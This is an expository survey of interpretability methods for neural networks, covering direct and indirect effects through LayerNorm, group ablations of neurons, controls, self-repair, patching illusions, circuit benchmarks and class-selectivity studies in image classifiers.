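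The total effect of a neuron is the change in the output when the neuron changes and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change when the researcher also holds a chosen mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is the part that goes through the mediator. For a neuron with activation *n* and average *n̄*, where *s* is the number LayerNorm divides by and *s*₀ is its original value, Stolfo and colleagues measured

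TE = average of |*L* − *L*(do(*n* = *n̄*))|

DE = average of |*L* − *L*(do(*n* = *n̄*, *s* = *s*₀))|

Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The bars mean absolute value. Without them, the changes could cancel out, because lower confidence increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. The share of the effect that depends on LayerNorm is 1 − DE/TE.

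The change from ablating a neuron can be described as an indirect effect of the text, with the neuron as the mediator, or as the neuron's total effect, depending on whether the text or the neuron is treated as the cause.

Stolfo and colleagues compared six of these "entropy neurons" with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.) The total and direct effects were about the same for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

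They also repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes GPT-2 very confident the second time through. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong.

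Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, later removed this mediator from GPT-2 models. They replaced LayerNorm's division with division by a fixed number and trained the models a little further so that they could adapt. The new models predict text almost as well as the originals. Ablating their entropy neurons changes almost nothing, as expected if these neurons work through LayerNorm.

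Baroni and colleagues, however, count the change in LayerNorm's division as part of the direct effect, because no other attention head or MLP layer comes in between. By their definition, much of what Stolfo and colleagues call indirect is direct. Researchers who report a direct effect therefore need to state what they held fixed.

A neuron can have a causal role in each of two models without explaining why the models differ. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in models before and after the extra training that turns them into assistants. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. That goes a little too far, since they could be more active in one version than the other.

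### All the subsets of twelve neurons

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an example of a group intervention. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When a particular group of 18 neurons is removed, the model answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed instead, the probability of "Scar" is still 0.91.

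The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or what they contribute. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied these questions using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

The simpler task used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For half of each group, Yavuz chose the neurons whose individual zero ablation reduced the margin the most. The other half came from the gradient estimates, so that the group could include neurons that have little effect on their own.

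The results were excellent by the usual standards. Zero-ablating all 12 neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect. The effect of ablating a subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron in it. Subsets that had large effects on one wording of a question also had large effects on other wordings. On ten new questions, ablating the group still reduced the margin by 24%.

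Then Yavuz replaced the activations with values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly moved, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Mean ablation had no effect either. The neurons' activations are nearly the same for every question. They are typically about 2.53 in size and typically deviate from their average by 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. The experiments gave no evidence that the neurons carry any information about Paris or Stockholm.

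The comparison with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, because it shows only that the selected group matters more than an ordinary group of the same size, not what it matters for. The transfer to new questions doesn't establish a general mechanism for recalling capitals either, since a constant that the model needs for every question would transfer just as well. Swapping values between these questions leaves in place anything they all share, such as the two-option format, so the neurons may still carry that information.

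For the other task, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba (the "bridge") and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on the 10 or 11 questions that each could answer reliably, and patched in activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

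Patching 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the bridge to the correct answer in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. In these cases, the models' written answers nearly always began with the bridge. Patching 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. Patching the selected neurons had much less effect on other two-step questions, even with activations from the matching first step.

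In the control that the capital-city group had failed, replacing these groups' activations with those from a different two-step question also reduced the margin, by about 85 to 92%, compared with 152 to 189% for the matching first step. So these neurons carry something specific to the question. But roughly half of the effect appears even when the new activations have nothing to do with Simba, which suggests that part of it comes from disrupting the original answer.

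The full group was rarely necessary to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across all the questions, the full group worked in 28 cases, and a single neuron was enough in 8 of them. In 17 of the 28, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the preferred answer.

Such separate subsets were common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so these numbers are only suggestive. Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern, however. If each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, any four of them can overturn a margin of 3.5, and the 12 contain three separate sets of four. Overturning a margin of 7.5 takes eight neurons,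 and any two sets of eight must overlap. Whether a group of neurons looks indispensable therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

The study is small, with one random group per question, and it intervenes only at the last token. Because it selects neurons mostly for their individual effects, it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. It also doesn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

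### Single neurons as units of analysis

Many researchers doubt that individual neurons are worth studying this way, because a concept may be spread over many neurons and one neuron may respond to several concepts. Much recent work therefore replaces neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can work just as well as these features.

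Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 458,000 neurons. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are", not "is", including in harder cases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They used two scores:

Faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

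Completeness = (*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

*C* is the selected circuit, and *m*(*M*) is the average margin of the intact model. The margin is *m*(∅) with every candidate unit mean-ablated, *m*(*C*) with everything except the circuit ablated, and *m*(*M* without *C*) with only the circuit ablated. If the intact margin is 5, the fully ablated margin is 1 and the circuit alone gives 4.6, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness. Faithfulness corresponds roughly to sufficiency, and completeness to necessity.

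About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two, came close to perfect on both scores. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse in earlier work. First, that work often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together, and circuits built from those coordinates must be about 100 times as large. Second, the common method for ranking units was noisy, and a better one closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

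They then studied how a version of Llama trained for conversation answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 highly ranked neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. With the "Texas" neurons suppressed, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. This is weaker evidence than the agreement test, because they chose the neurons by hand and used a separate multiplier for each group, which made the effects more likely to match the descriptions.

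Arora and colleagues studied a neuron in layer 23 whose automatically generated description is about the word "is" when referring to state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had earlier found no single neuron that changed a model's behaviour on any of their tasks, so whether changing one neuron is enough evidently depends on the model, the task and how the researcher looks for the neuron.

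These results justify using neurons as units in causal experiments. They don't show that behaviours usually depend on a single neuron, since even a simple grammatical rule required about 200 neurons.

### Controls

Any large enough disturbance will make a network worse, so the damage from ablating selected neurons means little without a comparison. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the 1% of units most involved in grammar reduced accuracy on grammatical tests by an average of 7.88%. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the apparent effect did not depend on which units were chosen.

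The random units should be similar to the selected ones in number and layer, and the intervention should change them by a similar amount. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses an unusually careful version of this control. It identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose activations for one language, such as Spanish, are distinct from those for six others. Replacing these activations with their average over the other languages raised the loss on that language by 1.198 on average, dividing the probability of the correct token by about 3.3. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013.

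One random set of neurons can't show how much random sets vary, so *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) compared entropy neurons with 100 random sets. In the small language model Phi-1.5, ablating the entropy neurons had a larger effect on whether answers came from the prompt or from the model's memory than ablating about 99% of the random sets did. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each of their edits with five matched random edits. For one of their four models, the selected edit was no better than the random ones.

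An even stricter comparison is with neurons that the same method selects for a different task, since those neurons are also important. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks that covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy on other tasks of the same kind fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. The contrast was strongest for language and weaker for physical and social reasoning, where the drop on tasks of the same kind was about four times the drop on tasks of a different kind.

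Researchers should choose replacement values as carefully as they choose neurons. To test whether a neuron carries particular information, they should take the new value from an input that differs in that information but is otherwise as similar as possible. The language study followed this principle by using averages from other languages, which preserve whatever the neurons do for text in general. Zero ablation would have removed that too, and the result can be misleading, as the capital-city neurons show.

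Interventions, like correlations, need to be tested on new inputs. Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the sign of one neuron's output in the smallest Gemma 4 model, which eliminated all 13 repetition loops in 128 attempts on the prompts and seeds used for selection. On 96 new attempts, the edit fixed five loops but caused three new ones, reducing the total only from 6 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also became less likely to finish its answers properly, which a count of loops alone would not have shown.

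Testing an intervention at only one strength can also mislead. In the same model, zeroing the three neurons that seemed to promote loops most strongly left 4 of the 13 loops in place, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that other neurons caused the rest. Reversing one of the three removed all 13, at least on the prompts used for selection. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) compares single-neuron interventions to drugs: a low dose does nothing, a moderate dose can control the behaviour, and an overdose wrecks the output. Depending on the dose, the same neuron can appear to control a behaviour or only to break the model. Testing several doses, and checking at each one that the model still writes coherent text, helps to distinguish the two.

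## When does changing a trained network give the wrong answer?

An intervention on a trained network measures how the output changes when one thing changes. This differs slightly from what researchers usually want to know, which is what a unit contributes when nobody interferes with it. Some interventions make a unit that matters look unimportant, and others make an idle unit look important.

### Two neurons that do the same job

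Suppose the film-review network has two neurons, A and B, that both respond to praise. The table gives the network's accuracy on positive reviews with each neuron working or ablated, for three ways later layers might use them. Losses and Shapley values are in percentage points.

| How the network uses A and B | Both work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works | Loss from ablating one | Loss from ablating both | Shapley value of each |
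|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Each adds its share | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Both are necessary | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose either of two neurons, A and B, is enough for a task, and ablating both lowers performance by 40 points. Ablating them one at a time has no effect, which suggests that neither matters. Ablating both reveals the loss but doesn't divide it between them. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides it by averaging a neuron's effect over every order in which a researcher could remove the neurons. Removing A first has no effect and removing it after B lowers performance by 40 points, so A's value is 20.

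The Shapley value gives redundant neurons credit, but it doesn't show whether neurons are redundant, because it is 20 in all three networks. A researcher can check by subtracting the two separate losses from the joint loss. The result is 40 when either neuron is enough, 0 when their effects add up, and −40 when both are necessary. Testing every subset takes much more computation as the number of neurons grows. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but 30 neurons have over a billion subsets.

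Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so on Lewis's definition its breaking depends on neither throw. Mueller argues that ablation can miss causes in the same way, and that this could bias the field's results if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

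It's unclear how often this happens. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so changing one unit still has some effect. But researchers often keep only the units whose effect exceeds a threshold, and two nearly redundant neurons may both fall below it.

Mueller recommends also testing units by setting them to a high activation when they are normally inactive. In the first network, switching on A alone raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, revealing a role that ablation did not show. In the third network, switching on A alone has no effect, although ablating it has a large one.

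### Causes that do not form a chain

Researchers often assemble a circuit link by link. This can give the wrong answer, because A can affect B and B can affect the output without A affecting the output. In Mueller's counterexample, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

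In a network, A can affect B and B can affect the output without A affecting the output. Suppose B = A and the output is B − A. Raising B by 1 with A held fixed raises the output by 1. Raising A by 1 also raises B by 1, but the output stays the same because A's direct effect cancels its effect through B. Mueller therefore advises researchers not to infer from the two separate links that A affects the output, unless A can affect the output only through B.

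The opposite policy, keeping only units that affect the final output, can leave unexplained what activates those units. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M included an autoencoder feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained when that feature becomes active. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

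### Self-repair

Some units act as backups that do little until another unit fails. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", partly using three attention heads that copy the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changes the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

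When one layer of a language model is ablated, later layers can partly compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named this behaviour after the monster that grows new heads, and measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. On each prompt, the researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original answer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer, while MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly silences units and that other researchers had suspected was the cause.

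Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the resulting change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On average, self-repair made up for only part of the head's contribution, but the amount varied widely. On some tokens it exceeded the contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

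Part of this repair is arithmetic. Removing a head usually shrinks the number LayerNorm divides by, which magnifies whatever is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the smaller divisor magnifies the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

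Individual neurons can also compensate for an ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, at least one neuron offset 10% or more of the head's effect in over 40% of cases, but the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

The word "repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly doesn't. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core neurons' activations by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its natural value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement of the opposite truth, and at λ = 0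 it is halfway between. For each later unit, they measured how much it contributed to the verdict at several doses and fitted a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is its response to the core. A unit with a negative γ, called a counterweight, offsets part of the core's signal when the network runs normally. When a researcher removes the signal, the offsetting stops. Of the 81 later units, many of them single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with no sign of a threshold where a backup switches on.

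This account is compatible with heads that look dormant. Suppose a unit has own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. It contributes nothing at λ = 1, so ablating it in the intact model has no effect, but it contributes 0.5 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Their main evidence comes from one task, however, and they chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The proportion of counterweights may be very different for other tasks and units.

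Related evidence comes from whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, a layer routinely reverses part of what the previous layer has just written. When they doubled the previous layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote something similar in its place, especially early in the network. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between adjacent layers, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

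Whichever account is right, the ablation correctly measures the total effect of removing the unit. But a small total effect does not mean that the unit contributes little to the intact network.

### Activations that never occur

Expressing an ordinary ablation as a dose (λ) also shows how far it can push a network. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting the activation to 2 removes the difference (λ = 0), and setting it to 1 reverses the difference (λ = −1). Zero ablation sets it to 0 (λ = −2), which is below the neuron's activation on either statement.

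Mean ablation doesn't always make a smaller change. If the neuron's activations on another pair of statements are 2.6 and 2.4, and its average over all statements is 2, then replacing 2.6 with 2 gives a dose of −5. This change of 0.6 is three times the difference under study, 0.2, even though the neuron may well have an activation of 2 on other inputs.

A value that is common for one neuron can be impossible in combination with the values of other neurons. If two neurons always rise and fall together, setting one to zero (zero ablation) while the other is active creates a state that later layers never received in training. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Setting both to their averages puts them at the centre, which no input produces. If the output then gets worse, the network may have lost information it needs, or later layers may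 be handling an impossible state badly. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. These measures limit the disturbance but don't rule out impossible states.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, takes a more radical approach, called coherent counterfactual ablation. It changes the input until the chosen neurons fall silent, so every state along the way is one that some input produces. At each step, a matrix *J* records how quickly each chosen neuron changes with each number in the input. The method moves the input by a small amount in the direction

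*v* = *J*⁺*u*

where *u* lowers all the chosen neurons that are still active at the same rate. *J*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *J*, picks the smallest change to the input that achieves this, or that comes as close as possible. The method then recomputes the activations and repeats the step.

Suppose a neuron computes *x* + *y* when the sum is positive, and the inputs start at *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. The smallest change that silences it lowers both inputs by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5. A neighbouring neuron that outputs *x* when *x* is positive then falls from 2 to 0.5. Neither neuron affects the other, but both change because they share an input. The method therefore can't separate the effect of a neuron from the effect of a common cause, which is what made intervention useful. A link found this way shows that two neurons respond to related aspects of the input, but not that one influences the other.

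Bleher uses the links to build directed simplicial complexes, structures that record which groups of neurons are jointly linked to which others. In two tiny hand-built networks that sort points into four quadrants, the strongest links followed the designed computation. But the method can miss a joint effect of two neurons that have no link to each other, and untrained networks produced complexes about as large as trained ones did. It is also unclear how to apply the method to language models, since text doesn't change in arbitrarily small steps.

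### Patching that wakes a dormant pathway

Many researchers patch a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, because a concept may not line up with any single neuron. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the amounts of it in the activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how changing a network can give the wrong answer, using an example with three hidden neurons. On input *x*, the neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The network therefore returns *x*. Only the third neuron contributes to this output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero.

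Suppose we now patch along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, from an input of 3 into an input of 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The difference in the disconnected neuron's activation between the two inputs determines how strongly the patch activates the dormant neuron, so the output changes exactly as it would if the direction carried the input.

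They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to use the order of two names, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. Replacing that MLP's entire activation with its value on a sentence with the names swapped raised the margin by 8%, slightly helping the right answer. But replacing the activation only along a direction found by optimisation reduced the margin by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that has no path to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For comparison, making the same replacement along a direction they found in the running list reduced the margin by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same check.

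In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they consider the examples valuable.

The toy network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that its hidden values have no uniquely correct coordinates. If the axes are rotated, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They argue that the real case is different, because a similar change of axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components.

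We can also describe this phenomenon as two signals in a layer that normally cancel. If one neuron adds *x* to the output and another subtracts *x*, patching the first alone changes the output, while patching both leaves it unchanged. Whether the first neuron "represents" *x* is partly a matter of definition. But the effect of patching it alone doesn't show that the network uses the layer to convey *x*, since the layer's net contribution is zero.

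*Whose Effect Is It?*, a 2026 paper on the same dispute, uses a patch of the whole activation as its comparison. It also points out that a patch along a direction never changes the activation by more than the difference between the two inputs, so a check that only looks for unusually large changes will miss the problem. A direction is not suspect just because it has a larger effect than the whole activation. The direction that Makelov and colleagues endorsed reduced the margin by 140.7%, while replacing the whole running list reduced it by 123.6%.

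### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every intervention works as intended, the results may fit more than one explanation. In the network where either praise neuron is enough, one researcher might say that the network recognises praise with neuron A, and another that it uses neuron B. Each can ablate the network's other praise detectors, find that accuracy stays at 90%, and report a perfectly faithful circuit. Both accounts are incomplete, but only removing the proposed circuit and testing what remains would show this.

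Méloux and colleagues generalised this problem in a 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites. They found that several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the same tests. Further interventions can sometimes distinguish between them, as with A and B. The rotated axes are a harder case because both descriptions agree on every input, so a researcher needs another reason to prefer one, such as simplicity. A claim to have found *the* mechanism therefore needs evidence against the alternatives as well as evidence in its favour.

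### Results on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits on common tasks. Each method ranks a network's connections, and the benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones as the circuit, at nine sizes from 0.1% to 50% of all connections. It patches everything else with activations from an altered input, then computes the circuit's faithfulness. The main score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so a perfect score is 0.

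*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how methods scored in an open competition based on MIB. The table shows some of the scores. The name task is the one with Mary and John, the colour questions are multiple-choice with the answer in the prompt, and the science questions come from the harder part of a school-level test.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Science questions, Llama-3.1 |
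|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, values from altered inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Competition entry that drops unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Competition entry that scores whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

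On the name task, several methods are close to perfect. Results on the other two tasks are less consistent, and the simplest method beats more elaborate ones when it takes its replacement values from altered inputs. The choice of replacement value also affects the results, but the benchmark uses altered inputs, which may favour methods that do the same.

A second score measures how strongly the circuits favour the right answer. The best entry scored 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 Small, and a score above 1 is possible only if some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Counterweights are a plausible explanation, because a circuit that leaves out the units opposing an answer will favour that answer more strongly. Such a circuit may be useful, but it poorly describes what the model normally does.

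Neither score shows whether a faithful circuit has left out a backup. Gong and colleagues tested a way to find backups on the name task, for which earlier researchers had already identified the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They measured the effect of ablating each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method needs a list of the main heads, so it can complete a circuit but not find one from scratch.

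### The unit was there during training

Better controls and joint ablations can improve an account of how a trained network works, but they can't show whether the network had to learn a particular unit. Later layers trained with that unit in place, so they may depend on it only because it was available.

Self-repair is especially puzzling because it protects networks against a kind of damage that they never encounter in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, so networks with backups learn better. Patrawala and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B and found that layers did not yet consistently reverse each other's output 5% of the way through training, but were beginning to by 21%. This shows when the reversals develop, but not why. To find out whether the reversals help, Patrawala and colleagues suggest changing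 the architecture so that fewer of them develop, retraining the model, and seeing whether it predicts text better or worse.

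## Do networks need class-selective neurons in order to learn?

Image classifiers usually contain class-selective neurons, such as ones that respond mainly to cats. Ablation studies have produced conflicting results on how much trained networks rely on them. Researchers have tested whether networks need to learn such neurons by training convolutional networks while keeping the neurons from becoming selective. In these networks, each "neuron" is a channel.

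### Three answers from ablation

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues started the debate in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), with an index borrowed from neuroscience. For each unit, they compared its average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the other classes. The class selectivity index, with a small constant that later studies added, is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

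Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation on any class, μ_rest is its average on the other classes, and ε prevents division by zero when a unit is never active. If a unit averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else, its index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and almost exactly 1 for a unit that responds only to cats. Multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the index unchanged, unlike the simple difference that Hayne and colleagues used. But the index can miss useful information. With ten classes, a unit that is always 1 for five of them and 0 for the rest scores only 0.38, although it splits the classes perfectly into two groups.

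Morcos and colleagues measured the selectivity index in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on new images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to raise the loss less.

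Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depend heavily on individual units do worse on new images. Of 200 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more robust to the removal of units and made their units less selective. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. However, batch normalisation changes much else about training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selectivity.

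Ablating a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which studied AlexNet networks, including one that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered this network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone reduced accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and ablating more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class.

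Among 365 classes, some will show large drops in accuracy by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer. The worst drops were smaller than those from ablating single neurons. Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selectivity poorly predicts damage to overall accuracy.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained dozens of small, fully connected networks for each setting. They removed neurons in groups to allow for redundancy, ordering them by a slightly different measure of selectivity. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective neurons usually did the most damage, at least in networks that use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative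 values with zero.

Amjad and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Suppose that ablating each of two neurons in an early layer, with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively. Ablating each of two neurons in a later layer, with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, lowers it by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, but selective neurons seem to matter less when the layers are pooled, because the later layer is both more selective and more redundant.

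Simpson's paradox can't explain the whole disagreement. Morcos and colleagues had looked at each layer separately, and in their CIFAR-10 network the relationship was negative in early layers and absent in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. Part of the positive relationship is trivial, because some layers contained many inactive neurons, which have no selectivity and whose removal changes nothing.

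### Training with a penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, intervened on training instead. The selectivity index is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how to adjust each weight to raise or lower it. This allowed them to use the index in a regulariser, a term added to the training loss that rewards or penalises a chosen property:

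loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean SI)

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over all the layers except the output layer, which has to be class-selective.

With α = 0, training is normal. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it, while the size of α determines how much selectivity counts relative to the task. Suppose the cross-entropy is 1.50 and the mean index is 0.35. With α = −1, the loss is 1.85. Reducing the mean index to 0.22 would lower the loss as long as the cross-entropy rose by less than 0.13. With α = −10, the same reduction would lower the loss as long as the cross-entropy rose by less than 1.3.

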